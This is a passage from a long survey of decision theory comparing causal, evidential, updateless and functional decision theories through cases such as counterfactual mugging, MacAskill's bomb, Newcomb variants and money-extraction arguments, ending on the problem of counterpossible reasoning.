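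CDT and EDT are both dynamically inconsistent in this case, but at different stages. Suppose the predictor scans your brain, then tosses the coin, then tells you the result. Before the scan, a causalist would bind herself to pay, because her commitment would affect what the scan shows. After the scan she would refuse to bind herself, even if the coin had not yet been tossed. An evidentialist would still bind herself between the scan and the toss, since her commitment would be evidence of what the scan had shown. She changes her mind only when she learns that the coin landed heads. An updateless agent pays at every stage, so she doesn't need to bind herself. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a practical advantage, because binding yourself takes foresight and often money.

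The same gap can arise without a predictor. In one puzzle, an absent-minded driver must pass two exits that look the same, and at each one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. In the usual version, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he drives on with probability *p* at each exit, the expected value of his trip is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², which is highest when *p* is 2/3. But when he reaches an exit, he may reason that there is a 3/5 chance that it is the first, because he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second only two thirds of the time. If he recalculates with this credence, the best value of *p* falls to 1/3. Acting on that at both exits would lower the expected value of his trip from 4/3 to 1, so an updateless driver keeps to 2/3. Milano and Perea report that most papers on the puzzle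 find a conflict between the best plan and the driver's updated beliefs.

UDT also doesn't give you a reason to pay to avoid information. Isaacs and Levinstein's evidentialist pays $1 to avoid learning what is in the opaque box, because she knows she would take both boxes if she knew. Someone who follows UDT can adopt the policy of taking one box whatever she learns. Extra information gives her more policies to choose from and removes none, so it can't lower the value of the best one, unless somebody treats her worse just for being well informed.

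With UDT, the act you choose therefore agrees with the act you would have bound yourself to, judged by your prior. This coherence requires more than never abandoning a plan. A causalist in the desert can foresee that she won't pay the driver, and so never plan to. Her acts match her plans, but she still wishes she could bind herself, and she probably dies. This coherence also doesn't settle whether an agent that follows UDT would keep it if the agent could rewrite its own decision rule. Demski wrote in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that it would. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some basic results about when agents that use various versions of UDT keep their properties over time.

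Academic philosophers had already defended similar ideas. Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice*, from 1990, holds that it can be rational to carry out a plan you have adopted even at a step where another act looks better. UDT goes further because it doesn't require you to have adopted a plan. Most people who met the counterfactual mugger would never have considered the possibility beforehand, but UDT would still have them act on the plan they would have made. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) identifies Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" decision theory as the closest academic relative. Meacham's principle is that you should do what you would have bound yourself to do.

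Causalists answer as they do in Newcomb's problem. If you can become someone who pays the driver while you are still in the desert, you should, but that doesn't make it rational to pay her once you are in town. According to *Functional Decision Theory*, Joyce and Simon Burgess, another causalist, accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time. MacAskill develops the idea into what he calls global CDT, which applies the causal test separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might assess. On this view, you should be the sort of person who pays, even though paying is the wrong act.

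Everyone in this dispute accepts that the policy of paying had the higher expected value in advance. They disagree about whether that gives you any reason to pay once you know how things have turned out.

### A bomb in plain view

MacAskill's main objection is a case in which following the best policy kills you. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in the left-hand box if she predicted you would take the right-hand one, and otherwise left it empty. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying she predicted you would take the right-hand box. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices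 again.

MacAskill thinks you should obviously pay the $100, as CDT and EDT recommend. But the policy of taking the right-hand box costs $100 almost every time, while the policy of taking the left-hand box does no harm unless the predictor makes a mistake. Judged by the prior, taking the left-hand box is better unless you value your life at more than 100 trillion trillion dollars. So FDT and UDT recommend that you take the left-hand box, even with the bomb in it.

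According to MacAskill, this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this constraint, if you know what state the world is in and what each act will bring, you should choose the act with the best result. Expected utility is a way of handling uncertainty, which is absent here.

A comment below MacAskill's article points out that the original wording doesn't specify whether the simulated version of you saw a bomb in the left-hand box. If it saw an empty box, the prediction didn't depend on what you do when you see a bomb, and UDT also recommends paying the $100. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* therefore restates the case so that the predictor forecasts what you will do on seeing a bomb, which makes the objection apply in full.

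Defenders reply that the case describes one disaster and leaves out the policy's successes. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) points out that people who would take the left-hand box find a bomb in it in only one of a trillion trillion cases. In the rest, they keep their lives and their $100. Demski argues more generally that a decision problem should come with an account of how people get into the situation it describes, and that we should judge a way of choosing by how well it does across everything that could have happened to them.

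This explains why the policy is good, but someone looking at the bomb knows that she is in the case where it fails, and she isn't choosing what happens in the others. An unlucky gambler can say that his bet was good when he made it, but he has no choice about paying, whereas she can still avoid the bomb for $100.

The case is harder to use against UDT alone, because Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying Parfit's driver. At the cash machine, you know exactly what each act will bring, and keeping the $1,000 has the better result. So anyone who rejects UDT because of this principle must either refuse to pay the driver or find another reason to pay her, such as a moral obligation to keep a promise. MacAskill can accept this, since he thinks paying is only what the right sort of person would do, but someone who is sure that a rational person would pay for purely selfish reasons can't.

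The stakes may also distort our intuitions. If you were about to take the left-hand box and saw a bomb in it, you would have excellent reason to think the predictor was much less reliable than you had believed. We are supposed to assume that you don't think this, but it is hard to imagine the situation without thinking it.

### Only as good as the prior

An agent who follows UDT judges every policy by her prior, so if the prior is bad, she may act badly despite the evidence she later sees. This problem is easy to miss in the standard cases because her prior is assumed to match the story. For example, in counterfactual mugging, she initially believes that the coin is fair and the predictor is honest, and gives no weight to anything else that might affect whether she should pay.

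Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) shows how much depends on the prior. Suppose your prior gives a 50% probability that you live in Lizard World, where the lizards greatly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. You actually live on Earth, where you meet the counterfactual mugger. If the lizards' reward is worth $20,000 and goes only to people who would refuse to pay the mugger, then under your prior refusing is worth ½ × $20,000 = $10,000, while paying is worth ½ × $4,950 = $2,475. Under UDT you therefore refuse, even if you have overwhelming evidence that you live on Earth, where there are no lizards to reward you.

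Such worlds are hard to exclude from the prior, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn about a world it doesn't yet understand, and a broad prior gives some probability to many strange worlds. Demski concludes that UDT's success on problems like counterfactual mugging is partly "imaginary". To solve them, an agent must first learn which problem it faces, and UDT doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on what it has learned.

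A defender can say that this agent has learned that she lives on Earth. She refuses to pay because, judged by her prior, the benefit in Lizard World outweighs the loss on Earth, and she has no better standard than that prior. Demski answers that a reason based on a prior is good only if the prior is good. Suppose we knew exactly what people valued and could build an AI that followed UDT, but we weren't sure which of two priors was the human one. We wouldn't want the AI to act forever on an even mixture of the two if it could find out which was right. Demski thinks we are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior we should use.

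Another of Demski's examples raises a doubt about UDT even when there is nothing wrong with the prior. You pay the counterfactual mugger $100. A week later it comes back and asks for another $100 for the same coin toss, and it will do this every week forever. If the coin had landed the other way, it would have given you $10,000 every week in which it predicted you would have paid. Before the toss, agreeing to each payment had an expected value of $4,950, so UDT has you pay every time. After 100 weeks you have spent $10,000, though you have known for almost two years that the world where you would be rewarded does not exist. Demski suspects that many people who would pay once would feel foolish by then.

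One compromise is to act on a prior that lags behind your evidence but eventually takes in every fact. You would pay the mugger for a while and then stop, and you would eventually disregard the lizards. This gives up some of the coherence that made UDT attractive, because at the start you would have preferred to bind yourself to go on paying. Demski offers the rule mainly to show that learning and updatelessness can conflict, and doesn't claim that rational agents must follow it.

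### How much mathematics to set aside

The conflict is sharper when you learn a mathematical fact. Suppose the mugger uses a distant binary digit of π instead of a coin. It asks you for $100 if the digit is 0. If the digit is 1, it pays you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid on 0. Before you calculate the digit, you think 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. You then calculate the digit and get 0. If you should disregard the result of the coin flip, perhaps you should also disregard the result of the calculation. Theorists call disregarding such results *logical updatelessness*.

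It is much harder to make sense of than the ordinary kind, because the digit, unlike the result of a coin toss, could not have been different. Standard probability theory also gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so an agent would need some other kind of prior to be uncertain about the digit. In 2009 Dai assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition" that supplied the necessary probabilities, and said that how it worked was an open problem.

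An agent also cannot set aside all its mathematics, because it needs arithmetic to work out that paying is worth $4,950. It has to use some of what it knows and disregard the rest, and there is no agreed way to decide what to keep.

The simplest proposal is to disregard observations but use everything you have calculated. You would then pay when the mugger used a coin and refuse when it used a digit you had worked out. But before working out the digit, you would have wanted to bind yourself to pay, so your plan and your act would again differ. You would also have had a reason to avoid the calculation, which is the kind of reason UDT was supposed to remove. These problems matter most when agents try to predict one another, because working out what someone else will do is itself a calculation, and each side may rush to commit before thinking much.

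### Revising the prior

Some defenders of updatelessness would let you change your prior when you become aware of a possibility you had never thought of, as opposed to one you had thought of and given a low probability. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) call an agent *closed-minded* if she sticks to her original policy after such a discovery, and *open-minded* if she asks what prior she should have had at the outset had she been aware of the possibility, and switches to the policy that is best under that prior.

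They illustrate this with a game of Chicken, in which Alice and another driver head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. The other driver perfectly predicts Alice's policy and then moves first. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. At first she is aware only of normal opponents, who swerve if they predict that she will drive on no matter what they do. Her best policy is therefore to always drive on, and she expects to get 0.

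Then the other driver doesn't swerve, which Alice had thought impossible. It occurs to her that some drivers might be crazy and never swerve, whatever they predict. If she is closed-minded, she drives on, and they crash. If she is open-minded, she works out the probability *c* that she should have given to a crazy opponent before the game began. Under that prior, driving on regardless is worth −10*c*, and swerving when the other driver doesn't is worth −1, so she should swerve if *c* is above 10%.

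This is still an updateless rule. If *c* is only 5%, Alice should drive on, because that policy is worth −0.5 and swerving is worth −1. Someone who updated in the ordinary way would always swerve here, since she can see that the other driver hasn't swerved. Driving on is the better policy in advance because a normal opponent would have predicted it and swerved.

An opponent can exploit open-mindedness. Suppose that Alice would settle on a value of *c* above 10%. A normal driver who predicts this can refuse to swerve just to make her think of crazy drivers, and she will then give way. She gets −1, but would have got 0 if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues also describe a version of the rule that keeps to the original policy whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable. They show that no rule can both always avoid exploitation and always follow the policy that is best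 under the revised prior. They prefer the exploitable version, because Alice now thinks that swerving was the better policy all along.

That seems right if the new prior really is better than the old one. But the proposal leaves open how Alice should choose *c*, and what it recommends depends on that choice. In a comment on Demski's article, one of the three adds that they also meant to allow changes that come from reflecting on how to set priors. This would help with Lizard World, since you could decide on reflection that giving it a 50% probability was ridiculous. But the more freely you can revise your prior, the less UDT constrains what you do.

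### Dai's doubts

Dai has become less confident about the theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai expresses uncertainty about "whether UDT is even on the right track" and lists several unsolved problems. One is logical updatelessness. Another is that UDT was designed for an agent that can inspect its own source code and reason mathematically about which other programs will give the same output. People can't do this, and it isn't clear how they should instead judge which decisions will match their own.

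The first item on the list concerns what the agent cares about. Most people care about themselves in particular. Before the toss in counterfactual mugging, you care about both outcomes because either might happen to you. After the coin lands heads, you will never be the person who would have received $10,000 on tails. If you care only about what happens to you, you no longer have reason to care about that person, so you no longer want to pay. UDT avoids this by assuming that your values cover every way things might have gone and stay fixed whatever you learn. Dai points out that human values don't seem to be like that, and doesn't know what UDT should recommend for people who have them.

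### A theory of commitment

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, published in July 2026, suggests keeping UDT's recommendations but giving up the claim that they are rational. It proposes making a "great commitment" now to act in every future case the way you would have wanted to bind yourself to act. Decision theory would still study which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" would study "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational".

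A person who has made this commitment still takes the box with the bomb in it. In the article, she breaks down in tears, paces around for an hour and finally takes it because she is loyal to her past self. She doesn't have to believe she is helping other versions of herself or changing the past, and she can agree with MacAskill that the act is terrible for her. The article compares her commitment to deciding in the evening to get up early, which can get you out of bed in the morning even though you don't feel like it.

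Causalists can accept much of this, since they already agree that you should bind yourself if you can. But it is doubtful that a private resolution could hold when your life is at stake, and the article treats this as an empirical question. If you would break your resolution on seeing a bomb, a good predictor will foresee that and put one in the box, so the commitment helps only people who would keep it.

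The proposal also differs from UDT on predictions made before the commitment. Under UDT, you act on the best policy even if the prediction has already been made. A causalist who makes the great commitment today has no reason to include predictors who examined her yesterday, because nothing she does now will affect their forecasts. The article argues that this hardly matters in practice, since nobody has yet predicted people accurately enough to distinguish those who would make the commitment from those who already follow FDT.

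## Whether a decision theory should be judged by how well its followers do

Most people who take one box in Newcomb's problem leave with a million dollars, and most people who take both leave with a thousand. Causal decision theorists accept this but deny that it counts against causal decision theory (CDT). The dispute is about when one group's success shows that its members chose better.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

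In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis reports that one-boxers taunted two-boxers by asking why, if they were so smart, they weren't rich. He replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to take by the time they chose; "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had already made the same point, that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards people for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

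*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes Joyce's retelling of the problem, which he wrote to make this answer more vivid. A rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He tells you that on Friday he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept. Refusing it now won't change your balance.

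In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells compares one-boxers to people with blue eyes. Suppose the opaque box holds a million if an observer judged yesterday that your eyes are blue, and that blue-eyed people tend to take one box. One-boxers will then be richer on average, but only because they had better opportunities. Wells thinks the same is true in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor looks for some feature of the brain that one-boxers tend to have, then only people with that feature get the chance of a million.

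A one-boxer can answer that you already know the colour of your eyes, so your choice gives you no further evidence about the box. Evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore recommends taking both boxes in the blue-eyes case, as Wells acknowledges. In Newcomb's problem, you don't already know what the predictor found, so your choice gives you evidence about it.

Lewis wanted to show that everyone must accept his moral, whatever their decision theory. He imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave the million for people who make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. But the announcement would make that choice good evidence of a million, and therefore rational according to EDT, which contradicts the story. A causalist can know as she chooses that the predictor has favoured the choice she considers irrational, but an evidentialist can't. Lewis concluded, with regret, that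 the argument was a standoff.

### What counts as the same choice

Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, imagines a dinner where guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT guests eat better, but this is no evidence that they choose better. Comparing results is relevant only if both groups faced the same choice.

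Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, explores what this requires through a conversation between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. The one-boxer imagines each of them playing many times with a 90% accurate predictor. With the usual prizes, she would average $900,000 and the two-boxer would average $101,000. The two-boxer objects that they would be playing in different circumstances, and asks how each would have done in the other's place:

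| | The million is there in 90% of rounds | The million is there in 10% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| **Take both boxes** | $901,000 | $101,000 |

The one-boxer compares the top left figure with the bottom right. The two-boxer compares figures within a column, where taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. The two-boxer argues that the predictor could have made every forecast before the first round, so neither player's choices determine which column that player is in. By the end of the conversation, she holds that rationality shows in how much wealth you create in the long run, not in how much you end up with.

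Schwarz agrees with her that two people face the same choice only if everything outside their control is the same, including what is in the box. Ahmed holds that they face the same choice if they have the same information. Followers of functional decision theory (FDT) count even more cases as the same. They compare everyone who plays the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, even though some players see a million and others see an empty box.

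Evidentialists who appeal to results must also explain some results that go against them. In a case from Arntzenius, the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. Evidentialists bet on the Red Sox either way, because they prefer winning $2 to winning $1 and losing $1 to losing $2. They lose an average of $0.70 per bet, while causalists bet on the Yankees and gain $0.70.

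Ahmed replies that we should judge results by what the bettor could foresee from her evidence when she chose. Given what the predictor has told her, the Red Sox are the better bet. But Schwarz points out that measuring success this way amounts to assuming EDT. He admits that he has no independent argument for his own measure either, and concludes that arguments from riches always beg the question.

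### Fair problems

The followers of any decision theory will do badly if someone sets out to punish them. *Functional Decision Theory* describes people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. This is usually a terrible rule, but its followers would do well if a reliable predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. A causalist can say that Newcomb's problem is rigged in the same way, and that the wealth of one-boxers supports their theory no more than these rewards would support "alphabetical decision theory".

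Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor in the alphabet story rewards people for how they decide, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will do. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasons. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They think FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem if the agent's beliefs are accurate.

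It is hard to define "depends" here without favouring one of the theories. As *On Functional Decision Theory* points out, a causalist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because what you get also depends on what is in the box, which you can't control. An evidentialist can say that an outcome depends on your act if the two are correlated, and by that standard EDT will often do better than FDT. FDT does best if "depends" means the kind of dependence that FDT itself uses.

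In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz also asks why a fair problem should respond only to what you do in that problem. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the clear box again holds $1,000, but the demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she found that you would take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the new problem. People who would two-box in the original usually get $1,001,000, while people who would one-box usually get $1,000.

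Yudkowsky and Soares's definition excludes this case, because the million depends on what you would do in a different problem. Schwarz doesn't see why that makes the case less fair, since in both cases the demon gives a million to people with a disposition she likes. The cases do differ, because nothing an FDT follower does in the new problem can get her the million. But a causalist says the same of herself in the original problem once the boxes are full.

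A reader replied in the article's comments that life contains many situations like Newcomb's problem, such as when people judge your character to decide whether to trust you, but very few like Newcomb's Revenge. This is a good reason to want a one-boxing disposition, but it doesn't show that one problem is fairer than the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention a difficulty for their own view. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT follower and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, but the FDT follower will always lose. They think we should instead compare her result with that of a causalist who has to act differently from a copy of herself. They don't yet have a general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

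### Single choices and whole lives

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) contrasts two ways of measuring success. One is to compare how people do when they face the same choice, such as two people who see the same contents in transparent boxes. CDT does better by this measure.

The other way to judge a decision theory by results is to look at its followers' whole lives, which also counts how their way of deciding affects the situations they get into. Schwarz compares this to asking which rule an engineer should give an agent to maximize its lifetime utility. The answer depends on the environment. FDT would be a good choice in a world full of predictors who reward one-boxers, but a bad one in a world where someone punishes FDT followers. Schwarz grants that purely selfish people might do better over their lives by following FDT in a world like ours, but he still thinks they would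 sometimes be choosing badly.

Greene draws a similar distinction but reaches the opposite conclusion. A scientist testing a drug changes one thing and measures the effect. In Newcomb's problem, an experiment could change the act while holding the prediction fixed, and two-boxing would gain $1,000. It could instead change the theory people follow before the predictor examines them, and then one-boxing theories would gain far more. Both experiments measure causal effects, so even someone who cares only about causes could favour one-boxing. Greene thinks we should test theories, and that EDT fails because its followers end up poor when the boxes are transparent.

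Following FDT isn't quite the same as choosing the disposition that is best for oneself, though. An FDT agent considers what would happen if the theory gave different advice, and that advice may also affect other people who follow it. In Schwarz's case Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, while a causalist in his position has none and is much happier.

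An FDT follower can object that this comparison includes only people who were born. If FDT gave the opposite advice, fewer of its followers would exist to enjoy their childless lives. Schwarz replied to a similar comment that he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT followers do better in this case. His reply seems right if we are counting how well actual people live. We can count the case as a success for FDT only if we include the loss to people who would never have existed, and nobody could observe that loss by comparing the theories' followers.

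Schwarz also suggests that a CDT agent could get many of FDT's benefits by caring about different things. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish causalist confesses. But if she cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own, no choice is better than silence under CDT, because silence reduces the total from ten years to two if her twin is silent and leaves it at ten if her twin confesses. Similarly, a causalist with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz would build a successful agent this way, although it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

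This may explain why evolution didn't need to produce people who follow FDT. But it doesn't help a selfish causalist decide what to do, since she can't choose to care about her twin at that point.

### An offer that causalists accept and lose by

A causalist gets $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and can say that she never had the chance to get more. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which she loses money even though she could have declined to take part.

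A seller offers you two boxes for $1 each. You may buy one or neither. Yesterday, she put $3 in each box that she predicted you wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box you buy, there is only a 25% chance that it has money in it, so on average you gain

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT and FDT therefore recommend buying nothing. CDT uses your credences about the boxes before you choose. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be your credences that the seller predicted you would buy nothing, the first box or the second box. The first box contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of the boxes has a 50% chance or better. By CDT's calculation, buying that box is worth at least

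0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

So a causalist buys it. As soon as she has paid, she agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

Lewis's answer helps much less here. Suppose the seller always expects people to buy something, and buyers choose each box equally often. Among the buyers who face an empty first box and a full second one, three quarters choose the first and lose $1, and the rest gain $2. They lose $0.25 on average, whereas someone who faced the same boxes and declined to buy would have lost nothing.

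The seller only needs to be right more than half the time, provided she adjusts the prize. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes and still make about a cent per sale.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then add a step that makes the loss certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A causalist knows that she will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 by doing so, so she pays the $0.20, although she could keep all her money by refusing both offers.

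### How causalists reply

A causalist might object that nobody could predict her well enough, but people are fairly predictable even when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. The causalist could toss a coin to choose, but a seller who sees her toss it could empty both boxes. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so CDT would advise against it.

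She might also defend paying on Monday by pointing out that CDT's advice about Newcomb's problem changes over time too. Oesterheld and Conitzer object that the advice changes there because you lose your influence over the prediction, whereas here you lose no influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday.

Another option is to revise CDT. A causalist who follows the policy she would have chosen on Monday avoids paying the $0.20, but still buys a box if the Tuesday offer is the only one. A causalist who considers several sets of probabilities, and judges each act by the set that gives it the lowest expected value, buys neither box but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard this as a substantial change to CDT.

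In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz replies that the argument uses the wrong credences. He thinks an option should look best at the moment you choose it. Deciding on either box makes the other look better, and deciding to buy nothing suggests that both are full, so you should stay undecided. If the seller can't predict what you will end up doing, you make a profit on average and have no reason to pay on Monday.

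If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz suggests that buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, or perhaps that rationality neither permits nor forbids any option. This answers the charge that CDT tells you to lose money, but gives a causalist no clear advice about an offer she could simply decline.

Schwarz finds a later case from Gallow more puzzling. You take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has forecast which box you will end up with, left that box empty, and put $100 in the next one and a $100 debt in the one before it. Suppose you take A. You can then end up only with A or B, and B is worth $100 more whichever of the two was forecast, so a causalist pays to swap. If the predictor is never wrong, the causalist ends up with an empty box and loses $60, while an evidentialist keeps the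 first box, which is also empty, and loses nothing.

In this case, Schwarz can repeat Lewis's complaint: the predictor put a debt in the box the causalist took first, but not in the one the evidentialist took. Schwarz agrees that it still seems odd to pay $60 to swap a box you could have chosen for nothing.

### A game that evidentialists lose

Wells thinks causalists can ask evidentialists "Why are you poor?" in a game where everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying is silly, because you get the same box either way.

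The complication is a light, which a predictor controls. If the box contains the cheque and she predicted that you would take it for free, the light is on. If it contains the bill and she predicted that you would pay, the light is off. Otherwise, she tosses a coin to decide. You can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it. If the predictor is never wrong, the evidential values are:

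| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| **You see that the light is on** | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| **You see that the light is off** | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| **You haven't looked** | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

An evidentialist who looks will pay $3,000 for the box whatever she sees. She knows this, so she pays $2,000 not to look, then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causalist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Neither the agent's choice nor the prediction affects what is in the box, so the evidentialist can't say the causalist was luckier.

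An evidentialist would avoid the loss if she could bind herself in advance to take the box for free. Wells replies that the causalist can't bind herself either and still does better. Wells thinks the argument refutes EDT, but it doesn't support CDT over the updateless view, because an updateless agent would also look at the light and take the box for free.

### Making everyone follow the same theory

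In June 2026, Sjölander argued that people keep claiming one theory does better than another without saying how they measure performance. He proposed a measure based on structural equation models, which statisticians use to study causes. In these models, an equation determines each variable from its causes and an error term, which covers everything else that affects it. Sjölander treats an agent as a full set of values for the error terms. To find the effect of changing a variable, you set its value directly, as in Pearl's causal graphs.

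He adds a variable for the theory each person follows and another for what they believe, so that the model separates people's beliefs from the facts. The measure is then E(U(d)), the average utility if everyone followed theory *d*. He has in mind a policy-maker who could promote a theory through education or regulation.

Sjölander also proposes "personal decision theory", on which you choose the act that you expect to be best for you. He defines CDT as choosing the act with the best average effect across the population. Suppose that smoking would be better for 60% of people and worse for the other 40%. If everyone had accurate beliefs and followed CDT, they would all smoke and 60% would get their better outcome, whereas all of them would get it if they followed personal decision theory.

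Sjölander proves that personal decision theory does at least as well as any other theory if people's beliefs are accurate and the theory affects their utility only through their acts. This is less impressive than it sounds, because having accurate beliefs here means knowing exactly what each act would do for you. The theory's followers therefore start with much better information. Many causalists would also say that CDT already tells you to use everything you know about yourself, and Sjölander suspects that some authors have understood CDT this way.

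In Newcomb's problem, the second condition can fail, because the theory you follow may affect the prediction. CDT and personal decision theory both recommend taking both boxes, and EDT recommends taking one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to forecast two-boxing if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. Making everyone follow CDT gains each person $1,000 but costs them Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so CDT does better only if

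Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001

If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, teaching people CDT doesn't change its forecasts, so Δ is 0 and CDT does better by $1,000. If the predictor reads people's brains and always detects the change, Δ is 1 and EDT does better by $999,000. Which theory does better depends on whether the forecasts would change with the theory, not on how accurate they are now.

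Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats two theories alike if they lead everyone to the same act. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's fairness condition, and it means FDT does exactly as well as EDT here. But a causalist can accept the whole result and still say that the policy-maker should teach an irrational theory because its followers do better.

### Which measure favours which theory

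The measures differ mainly in what they hold fixed when they compare people:

| What the comparison holds fixed | Better choice in Newcomb's problem | Better choice if both boxes are transparent | Theory it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the chooser can't causally affect | take both | take both | CDT |
| What the chooser knows | take one | take both | EDT |
| Only the rules of the problem | take one | take one | FDT and UDT |

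In Newcomb's problem, Sjölander's measure agrees with the last row if the forecasts depend enough on which theory people follow, and with the first row otherwise.

None of these measures is neutral, because the theories disagree mainly about what to hold fixed. *Richness and rationality* likewise argues that the riches of one-boxers don't settle whether CDT is adequate. Results are more informative when a choice does badly by every measure. Buying one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's boxes comes close, since buyers lose money on average even compared with people who decline the same boxes. That is strong evidence against a version of CDT that recommends buying, but not against Schwarz's version. Wells's game is less decisive against EDT, because an evidentialist can say that each of her choices was best given what she knew at the time.

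## Whether dependence without causation can be defined

To apply functional decision theory (FDT), you need to know what depends on the output of your decision procedure. The theory's defenders don't yet have a general way to work this out, and critics doubt that one exists.

### Supposing the impossible

Most suppositions we use in making decisions are about things that could have happened. If you took the train today, you can still work out when you would have arrived by car. FDT's suppositions, however, are about what a procedure outputs. A procedure that takes one box on a given input does so as a matter of logic, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,336, so it could not have taken both boxes on that input. To evaluate two-boxing, someone whose procedure takes one box must therefore use a *counterpossible*, a supposition that something logically impossible is true.

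In ordinary logic, any statement follows from an impossible supposition, which logicians call *explosion*. Suppose that the procedure takes both boxes, even though we can prove that it doesn't. Then "the procedure takes both boxes or the moon is made of cheese" is true, because its first half is. But our proof shows that the first half is false, so the second half must be true, and the moon is made of cheese. The same steps would prove any other statement.

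Yet some counterpossibles seem better than others. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, which says roughly that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The claim that internet encryption would fail if P = NP would still seem right even if someone had proved that P and NP are different. Ordinary logic can't explain why this claim is better than the claim that the encryption would be safe, because both conclusions follow from a false supposition.

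### Schwarz's three worries

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. One of his worries is explosion, where an impossible supposition implies everything. Mathematicians prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and deriving a contradiction, and they accept whatever follows from the supposition, however absurd. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing would imply that the opaque box is empty, and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square. FDT could not use such suppositions to rank options.

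MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* also argues that the laws of physics depend on mathematics, so a world where a sum had a different answer might not contain atoms. Evaluating any act that FDT doesn't recommend would then mean imagining a worthless universe.

Schwarz also worries that the supposition would make your credences incoherent. While you suppose that your procedure takes both boxes, you presumably remain certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that it takes one box. You would then be certain of the axioms and certain that something they imply is false, which the laws of probability don't allow.

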